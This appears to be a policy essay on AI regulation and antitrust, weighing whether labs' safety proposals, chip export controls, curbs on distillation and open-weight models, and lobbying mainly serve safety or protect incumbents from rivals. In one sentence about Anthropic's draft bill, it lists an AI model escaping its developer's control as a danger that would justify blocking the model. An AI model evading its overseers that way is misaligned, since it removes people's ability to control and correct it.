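Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Many would welcome guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A business review letter does not prevent consumers or state attorneys general from suing, so it would not have protected the companies from *Buist*. Guidance is probably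 enough for information sharing and joint tests, but the companies would need a statute for a binding agreement on speed, where Felstead's worry seems justified.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose something weaker than any of these. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

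The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast the labs develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It also does not exempt the labs from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that government officials' tacit approval was no defense for oil companies that had schemed to raise prices.

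This group would be poorly suited to forming a cartel, although many cartels begin with regular meetings between competitors. It includes Meta, which opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs. Much of the money the labs saved by slowing down would come out of Nvidia's sales.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

If a slowdown serves safety, the labs could accept several conditions that a cartel would find inconvenient. The Banks and Schiff bill requires few of them.

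| Safeguard | Why a cartel would dislike it | Does the bill require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement names a specific danger | It would need a real danger to point to | Yes, in the notice |
| It ends when the danger has passed | Its members want the savings to continue | No |
| Independent evaluators decide when to pause and resume | Its members could not choose the most profitable pace | No |
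| The terms are public | Customers and rivals could object | No, the notice is secret |
| Members don't discuss prices or customers | They could not coordinate their sales | Only for information sharing |
| Developers below the danger level may catch up | New competitors would take sales | Not explicitly |
| Members spend what they save on safety research | There would be little left to gain | No |

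The last condition does the most to remove the financial motive. In the example, each lab saves 50 by going slowly. If it had to spend that 50 on safety research, its costs would be 80 again and it would earn 20, the same as when both labs raced. Only a lab that valued the safety research, or feared an accident, would still want the agreement. The condition would be hard to enforce, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a lab could label much of its ordinary research as safety. Embedded evaluators could check the accounts, but they would have to be willing to argue with the lab about what counts as safety research.

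## Limits on chips, copying and open-weight models

A slowdown that applied only to American labs would give Chinese developers time to catch up, but the United States can restrict the inputs those developers rely on. Most frontier developers depend on chips from one American firm, Nvidia, and many developers behind the frontier also train on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation. Supporters of a slowdown therefore often combine it with limits on chip exports, action against distillation, or duties that open-weight developers cannot meet.

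These measures fit Salop and Scheffman's theory better than anything else in the debate. The large coal mine gained from higher wages only because its own costs rose less than 55% as much as the small mine's. A leading AI company whose chips don't become more expensive doesn't have to meet that condition. It gains as long as its rivals have some sales and would sell less if their costs rose.

| Measure | What becomes dearer | For whom | What the US leader pays | Who else pays |
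|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Advanced chips | Chinese developers | Nothing, or less than before | Chip makers |
| Limits on rented chips | Computing power in foreign data centers | Chinese developers | Nothing, or less than before | Foreign data centers, their lenders, chip makers |
| Action against distillation | Answers from stronger models | Developers behind the frontier | Safeguards and some lost sales | Honest customers blocked by mistake |
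| Duty to monitor or recall models | Publishing a model's weights | Open-weight developers | Monitoring that it mostly does already | Companies that run or adapt open models |

### The rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, but it loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had presumed that it would refuse licenses to sell the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, including that the exported chips have at most half the total computing power of those shipped to American customers. This cap comes close to requiring that the United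 States keep a lead over China.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the license requirement also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But a Chinese developer could rent time on someone else's chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing any.

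A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters anywhere need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of the government's measure of processing performance, or about 760 H200s, at one site or across linked sites. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says this threshold covers almost any AI data center. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

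The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, as long as the exporter reports the sale, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. American cloud companies may gain from this more directly than any AI developer, although they too lose large Chinese customers.

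The Biden administration's earlier AI Diffusion Rule might have imposed some costs on the leading developers, because it would have controlled exports of certain model weights as well as chips. The government said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally withdrew most of it, including the part on weights.

### How far behind the rivals are

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models still trailed the strongest American models by some months. The lag that customers see also depends on how often a developer releases models. If a model is six months behind at release and its successor takes another six months, the lag grows to a year just before the successor appears. If the successor takes a year, the lag grows to 18 months.

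Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, reportedly expects this kind of delay. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, says the interval between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if the company loses all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could push that release into 2027.

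If longer intervals halve the rival's pace in the earlier illustration, to 1 point a month, the rival reaches 100 after a year and the leader reaches 124. The gap averages 18 points instead of 12, so the leader can charge each customer an extra $216 over the year instead of $144. No freeze, cap or speed limit in that comparison was worth as much to the leader, and this measure does not slow the leader.

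But the $216 figure holds only if the Chinese company is the leader's closest competitor. If another American lab has a model at 97, the leader can charge only for its 3-point lead, whatever happens to Moonshot. Chip controls don't restrict American rivals, and competition among them could eliminate most of the gain. The rest would come mainly from customers who want a cheap model that is good enough, because Chinese open-weight models hold down prices in that part of the market.

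The reported delays are also forecasts made a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot's forecast assumes the worst case. Chinese developers may get some licenses, use Chinese chips or design more efficient models. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

Some may also keep getting restricted chips illegally. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand and distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. If he is right, help that the rules were meant to prevent has already narrowed the gap, and strict enforcement would widen it. Enforcement would achieve less if Moonshot built Kimi K3 mostly through its own work.

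The leader's own costs may even have fallen. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of the company behind this price index as saying that Asian data centers were "trying to broker it into the US". A developer renting 10,000 of these chips around the clock would save about $46 million a year at the lower price. But we cannot tell how much of the drop came from the rule. The government had announced it only about a week before 24 November, and Nvidia had begun shipping a newer system, which would make B300s less valuable anyway.

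### Answers as an input

Distillation lets a developer train its model on a different input, the answers of a stronger model. The developer pays the ordinary price for each answer, which covers little of the cost of building the stronger model. If half of the rival's 2 points a month came from copying, blocking it completely would slow the rival as much as losing its overseas chips did in the illustration.

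To block distillation, the leader has to look for suspicious accounts, give up the fees that distillers pay, and sometimes turn away honest customers whose questions look like a distiller's. Kratsios said Moonshot kept switching its means of access to avoid detection, so the leader has to keep looking. Blocking does seem to have some effect. One of The Business Times' sources said GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because safeguards were becoming more effective, though a company that is behind schedule has a reason to blame somebody else.

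A company can do most of this without a new law by enforcing its own terms of service. Liebeler's remark about General Motors' factories applies here, since refusing to let a rival use one's property always raises the rival's costs. Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation, which he called fair, from covert theft of American technology. A law that kept to this distinction would mainly help companies enforce their contracts.

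A general ban on distilling other companies' models would help the leader much more. Developers routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. The leader could still do this, but a start-up would first have to build a strong model of its own. The ban would restrict American newcomers and university researchers as well as Moonshot, even if they had permission to use the outputs.

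### Duties that no amount of money can meet

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published its model's weights cannot do this for copies running on other people's machines. A duty to monitor or recall every copy would therefore raise the closed company's costs modestly but force the open-weight developer to stop publishing weights.

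Removing open-weight models from the market would affect prices more than chip controls do, because their users would have to pay a closed model's price or do without. Export controls on chips delay the next Chinese open model, but an American company with its own chips can still run those already published as cheaply as before. Open models are also so cheap that raising their cost would hardly help a closed competitor.

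An open-weight developer can meet some duties, such as writing a safety plan, paying for an audit and having a model tested before publishing it. It can also report the accidents it hears about, though it will hear about fewer than a closed developer would. But it cannot obey an order to restrict a model already in use, and Anthropic's framework would let the government issue such orders in extreme cases. The framework's exemptions protect small developers from these orders, but would not protect a large company such as Meta if it published its most capable models.

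Lawmakers could put the monitoring duty on whoever runs the model. A company that sells access to an open model on its own servers can watch for misuse much as Anthropic does. The alternative is to put the duty on the developer, who cannot meet it. The two versions don't serve safety equally well, because someone planning an attack can run a private copy that nobody monitors. If they did, choosing the impossible duty would look suspicious by Yandle's test. For a model that could help build a biological weapon, a thorough test before publication is the only one of these duties that would come in time. For a model with no such ability, the impossible duty seems to add nothing except protection from a cheap competitor.

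### Why chip makers and data centers object

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. The company expects $130 billion in the next quarter, a forecast that assumes no sales of data-center computing in China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

Nvidia still has reasons to lobby against the controls. Every customer the government excludes is one fewer bidder for its chips, and a Chinese developer that has rewritten its software for Chinese chips may never switch back. The November rule also affects sales outside China. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia about a temporary suspension of shipments.

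Companies that have already built data centers there are in a worse position because they cannot move them. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and some of the projects depend on Chinese demand. Their owners will rent to other customers at a lower price if they have to. Garcia Herrero counts the lenders among the losers too.

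Nvidia also has a stake in the dispute over open models. Everyone who runs one needs chips, and a chip maker is better off selling to many developers than to one dominant buyer who can bargain. In November Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing open models. Parekh adds that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas the capability thresholds Amodei now prefers would not. Chip makers can therefore accept thresholds much more easily than a cap.

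### The security case and Huang's reply

Supporters mostly defend the controls on military grounds. Both parties did so at a hearing on 3 December, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said the race with China "is not simply about market share" but about preserving American sovereignty. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted to "let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us." She accused Huang of putting national security at risk for years to increase Nvidia's profits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives a narrower reason for the November rule, saying that it keeps companies from using rented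 chips to get around the existing limits on shipments.

A slowdown gives people who worry about safety another reason to support chip controls. Amodei writes that not building AI at all could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". If American labs in the illustration slowed to half speed while a Chinese developer continued at full speed, the developer would catch up within a year. Chip controls that also halved the developer's pace would preserve the 12-point gap. Someone who didn't care about Anthropic's profits could still want these controls, because Congress might never agree to slow American labs without them.

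Huang (2026) answered with three principles in *Statement of Jensen Huang*. The world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, America should get the best chips first and in larger numbers than any other country, and open models matter because they let researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety. Huang concedes a good deal with the second principle, since he accepts that China should have less. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he also told the committee he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. In his written statement, he said no company could stop the smuggling alone.

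The real disagreement is over the first principle. China's dependence on American chips gives Washington influence only if Washington is sometimes willing to withhold them, and each time it does, Chinese companies have more reason to find another supplier. Moonshot's forecast suggests that it could not replace its rented Nvidia chips quickly. This supports the controls in the short run, but it is little evidence for or against Huang's fear that they will eventually create a strong competitor. Huang is right that outside researchers can study open-weight models in ways that closed companies rarely allow. But they can also study models that are a generation old, so this is a weaker argument for publishing the most dangerous ones.

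### What the leader's gain leaves open

Anthropic supports chip controls and Nvidia supports free trade in chips, and each profits from the policy it supports. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a policy, we would have to reject both.

Suppose a chip limit earns American developers $5 billion a year and costs Nvidia, foreign data centers and customers $8 billion, leaving aside what Chinese developers lose. It would then do $3 billion more harm than good each year. But if it also cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent an average of $10 billion of harm a year and be worth having. The developers would gain $5 billion either way. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is much harder to estimate than anybody's profits.

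A large private gain is still a good reason to ask whether a narrower rule would be enough. The November rule covers rentals by civilian Chinese companies as well as military ones, although one of the January conditions for selling H200s specifically excludes military users. There is a plausible security reason to cover civilian companies, because an army can download an open-weight model that one of them trained. The exemption for American buyers in Malaysia and its neighbors is harder to assess. American companies may be easier for Washington to supervise, but an American cloud company would also have wanted this exemption for commercial reasons.

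## What AI companies have lobbied for and against

We would expect a bootlegger to support a rule in the form that burdens its rivals most and to resist any rule that mainly binds itself. AI companies have now lobbied on enough laws for us to compare this prediction with what they did.

| Choice facing a leading company | If it wants protection from rivals | If it wants safety |
|---|---|---|
| A duty it already performs | Supports it | Supports it |
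| A duty that costs rivals more than itself | Supports it | Supports it if it makes AI safer |
| A duty only on companies its own size | Usually opposes it | Supports it if it makes AI safer |
| An exemption for small competitors | Opposes it | Accepts it while their models are not dangerous |
| A government power to stop its models | Resists it, unless rivals would be stopped more often | Accepts it |
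| A restriction on a cheap competitor, with no safety benefit | Supports it | Opposes it |

The first two rows barely distinguish the two kinds of company. A third kind, which wants as few rules as possible, would also resist duties on itself. Resisting regulation is therefore poor evidence that a company is a bootlegger. Asking for a burden that falls mainly on others would be better evidence.

### Altman's license

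In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. OpenAI was then the leader, and licensing would have imposed a fixed cost and a wait for approval, which can protect a leader from competitors. Altman also told the senators to spare smaller companies and open-source projects. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that he wanted to raise rivals' costs, because he was not yet committing himself to any particular bill.

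In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's labels to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software.

In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle later described Altman as a Baptist for his appeal to human survival, which "may well be altruistic", but said he could also be a bootlegger because OpenAI would help write the standards for everyone else. Yandle also named Microsoft and Google as potential bootleggers after they too called for regulation. He expected companies and officials to meet continually, and competitors to learn about each other's products while the government watched.

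In an essay, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts safety advocates as mostly sincere Baptists and the established developers as bootleggers. It points to strong competition among developers. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by some 80% since 2023. That pressure gives companies a reason to want the government to hold back their competitors. This is evidence of a motive, but R Street names no bill that a developer supported because it would hurt a rival. It adds that companies may also join in writing rules because they expect worse ones if they stay out.

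*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, but it gives a different account of the technology industry's lobbying. It calls the industry "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, and says that large companies have more often exploited existing rules. Its greater concern is other groups that might influence a regulator, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, whose work AI threatens. These groups could also act as bootleggers, with AI companies as their rivals.

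In 2023, AI regulation seemed to have both the Baptists and the bootleggers that Yandle thinks a law needs. Researchers and executives had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the biggest companies were asking for regulation. Yet Congress had created no licensing agency by the end of 2026. Yandle never said that having both groups was enough, so this does not refute him. But it suggests that the companies wanted licensing less than they said, as does their lobbying in Europe in 2023.

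Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed officials for lighter treatment under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The heavier duties would also have applied to other makers of general-purpose models, including small ones. A company hoping to profit from its rivals' compliance costs might have welcomed these duties, so OpenAI behaved more like a company avoiding regulation. It may also have believed that Europe should regulate uses rather than models, a view shared by many people with no financial stake in OpenAI.

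### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill to regulate frontier models, was the first serious American test. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and be able to shut the model down.

OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that it could slow progress and that such rules should come from the federal government. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic at first refused to support it without changes. It asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred.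 After legislators made several of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain.

OpenAI had the most users, while Meta published its models' weights and could have faced claims over copies that other people had modified. A bootlegger could have used the threat of such claims to burden Meta, but OpenAI sided with Meta.

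A more careful version of the theory explains why OpenAI, the largest AI company, tried to stop the bill. The bill exempted the small companies that a fixed cost might have driven out, while OpenAI would have taken on new duties and legal risk. Salop and Scheffman would not expect a leader to want such a law unless Meta's difficulties let the leader charge much more. But this version does not support the popular accusation that any safety law benefits the largest AI company.

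Anthropic's conduct has several possible explanations. It may have sincerely thought the bill's first draft was too rigid, or it may have wanted less exposure to lawsuits. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his own company, xAI. He had long warned about AI, but he was also feuding with OpenAI, which had more to lose from the bill than xAI did.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Covering smaller models too would have made the law much harder on start-ups, so addressing his safety concern would have done more to protect the leading companies from competition, though they had not asked for this change.

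### The state laws that passed

Anthropic endorsed California's next AI safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The law mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. It leaves out many of the earlier bill's requirements, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

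Anthropic already published such plans, so its endorsement is only weak evidence that it is sincere. Suppose a sincere company would endorse such a law 90% of the time and a self-interested one 75% of the time. Someone who initially thought Anthropic was 50% likely to be sincere would then raise that estimate to only about 55% after the endorsement.

Illinois's SB 315 is more informative because it adds a yearly outside audit. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May 2026, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). The audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the two companies supported a requirement that would bind them and exempt nearly every start-up. A company trying to keep out newcomers would not ask for such a rule, but endorsing the bill could still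 suit a company that expected Congress to replace the state laws soon, or one that feared a stricter bill.

Anthropic had also defended states' ability to regulate AI. In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Amodei argued against it in The New York Times. He wanted a national transparency standard, with state laws to fill the gap until Congress passed one. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that Anthropic was an incumbent trying to block its rivals.

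That article's point about fifty different state laws is reasonable, because reading them all costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and some state proposals included audits and even criminal penalties. But the article's main expert, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go", which is close to what Amodei proposed. If a patchwork of state laws protected large developers, OpenAI should also have wanted to keep it, but in March 2025 it had asked the White House to protect developers from state laws.

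### OpenAI's federal proposals

The same OpenAI submission contains the clearest case of a developer asking for restrictions on a competitor. OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and recommended that friendly countries ban Chinese models that created security risks. A ban would have cost OpenAI nothing and removed a low-priced competitor from important markets. Chinese law does give the government power over Chinese companies, so the request could come from a sincere worry about security, but the same argument would also serve a company seeking a commercial advantage.

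OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 is harder to classify. Its yearly audits and federal tests would apply to OpenAI, which had already cooperated with voluntary testing. The blueprint is more detailed than Altman's 2023 proposal but gives the government less power to stop OpenAI. The agency Altman proposed could have taken away a company's license, while the blueprint's federal testing body could not block a release.

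A leading company that wanted to use licensing to delay its rivals would have kept supporting it. OpenAI seems to have backed away from it more because it had considered that it would have to wait for licenses too. The change may also be sincere, since a government veto can be slow, mistaken or political. The evaluation that federal agencies might require before buying a model fits the bootlegger reading better than anything else in the blueprint, because it could affect small developers that the other duties exempt.

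### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), a model could be blocked under the bill only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

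Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under Anthropic's leaked bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. This was the weaker option in Anthropic's June framework.

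Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would license outside evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. The draft also required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also found improvements, such as better rules on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

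Safety advocates were furious. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company, long seen as the safety-promoting lab, as now "on the defensive". Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reports that in June Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. The draft seems to break with that position, since it is hard to see how a bill with self-certified evaluators would count as rigorous.

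The draft fits half of the prediction. Anthropic was resisting a power that would bind it, perhaps more tightly than its rivals, because its models would often be the first to become dangerous. The draft doesn't fit the other half, because a company trying to keep out competitors would have asked for expensive audits and strict licenses. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Cheap audits help small developers, and so does a single federal law in place of several state ones.

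Hashim's simpler explanation is that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from a hostile administration. The government had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models earlier in the year and lifted them after the company added safeguards. A company with that experience might fear a government veto even if it thought the veto was good for safety in general.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the clause on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, everyone takes it as the company's request.

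According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that the wording on state laws was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would join the lobbying himself.

This makes it less likely that Amodei planned to say one thing in public and another in private. But the draft is better evidence than his essays of what Anthropic was willing to accept, because bootleggers care about the details of a law and lobbyists supply those details.

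### Money in elections

Companies and their executives have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up separate committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

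On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation. The group later spent more than $3 million supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won a seat in Congress in November. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that his opponents criticized the spending. Wiener replied that he had earned the group's support by getting AI regulation passed before any other American lawmaker.

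The donation looks like what Yandle would expect, since a company is funding a politician who writes safety laws, but Wiener's views fit this explanation less well. He wants a strong federal regulator, mandatory audits, a requirement that developers be able to switch off their models, and no broad federal override of state laws. He disagrees with Anthropic's draft on at least two of these. If the company wanted laws that were easy on itself and hard on its competitors, it could have supported a candidate whose positions better suited that aim. The donation is also consistent with a company wanting to be on good terms with whoever will regulate it.

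Brockman's donations also make OpenAI's position harder to interpret. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law with yearly audits while Brockman, its president, helped fund a campaign against lawmakers who write such laws. He gave as an individual, and a person can support one AI law and oppose others. Still, anyone inferring OpenAI's wishes from its endorsements should also consider its leaders' political donations.

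### The coalition against regulation

Yandle's theory applies just as well to people who want fewer rules. Some companies make money from the absence of regulation, and their moral argument comes from people who oppose regulation on principle or think it will stop useful inventions. Andreessen has such a financial interest because his firm invests in AI start-ups that would have to obey the rules he criticizes. Both he and the chief executives he called bootleggers may believe their own arguments.

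Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, describes some sincere opponents of AI safety bills. The legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein and the policy writer Dean Ball agree that AI could cause disasters and that carefully targeted rules are needed. But Ball and Rozenshtein opposed SB 1047, and Frazier opposed the RAISE Act. They objected that the bills used vague terms, that states lacked the staff to enforce them, and that compliance could be harder for small developers.

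Salib, who is generally skeptical of AI regulation, considers the three among the most honest writers on the subject. He replies that their objections apply to almost any law, since all laws contain vague terms and any fixed cost is harder on a small company. He thinks the two bills did better than most because they covered only companies spending over $100 million on training, which can afford to write a safety plan.

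The details of the proposed ban on state laws can matter to this coalition too. According to Salib, all three scholars wanted a uniform federal law to replace state ones. The 2025 proposal would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without adding a federal safety law. Companies that wanted no rules would have got everything they asked for, while the scholars, like the Baptists in Yandle's story, would have won only a partial victory. They would have got half of what they wanted and had to hope for the federal law from an administration that opposed AI safety regulation.

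The coalition had money and sincere supporters, but it lost in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. It had done better in California the year before, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after eight Democratic members of Congress told him it could damage the state's "innovation economy". A later federal draft came closer to what the scholars wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes this June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which combined a shorter ban with federal rules. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

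Opposing regulation also benefits the public if the rules it stops are bad. A start-up investor who lobbies against a pointless licensing scheme helps other start-ups and their customers. We have to judge the rule itself to know whether lobbying for or against it benefits the public.

### What studies of capture have found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about regulatory capture, which it defines as industry turning regulation toward private benefit and away from public benefit. The experts' main concerns were that capture would leave AI unregulated, produce weak regulation, or make regulation favor some policy goals too heavily over others.

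The experts also described how companies gain influence. They mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials pay attention to, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They mentioned advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, control of information in nine, and influence over the media in seven. The high status that officials give to people from the industry also came up in seven interviews.

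These are opinions from a small group, and the study did not measure whether companies got the laws they wanted, but it does separate two accusations of "capture". A company can capture policy by winning a rule that hurts its competitors, as Sacks accused Anthropic of doing, or by preventing a rule that the public needs. The lobbying against SB 1047 fits the second accusation much better. Emphasizing some goals over others could fit either. For example, the AI Now Institute complains that talk of human extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, and that most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry.

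*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues) identified 249 instances of methods that companies use to influence regulation. The most common types were influence over public debate and knowledge, and attempts to evade or reinterpret existing laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. All three are arguments for fewer rules, whereas a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would need an argument for more rules, such as safety. The count includes only known instances, so it does not measure how often companies tried to influence regulation or how often they failed.

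*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by contrast, argues that lawmakers who rush to make AI safe may hand power to the dominant companies, because officials know too little about the technology and have to ask those companies for advice.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of this argument. When an American federal agency considers a rule, anyone can send it written comments. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each one cited. If companies were controlling regulators by supplying the technical evidence, their comments should have contained more of it.

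Comments from businesses offered less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small group of organizations accounted for over half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information they supply in public comments alone.

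The result does not show that companies have little influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately affected final rules. An agency may take a short letter from a large employer more seriously than a long, footnoted one. The study also covers only comments sent to agencies through a public channel. Anthropic sent its draft bill privately to a few congressional offices, and the public could compare it with the company's essays only because someone gave it to Politico.
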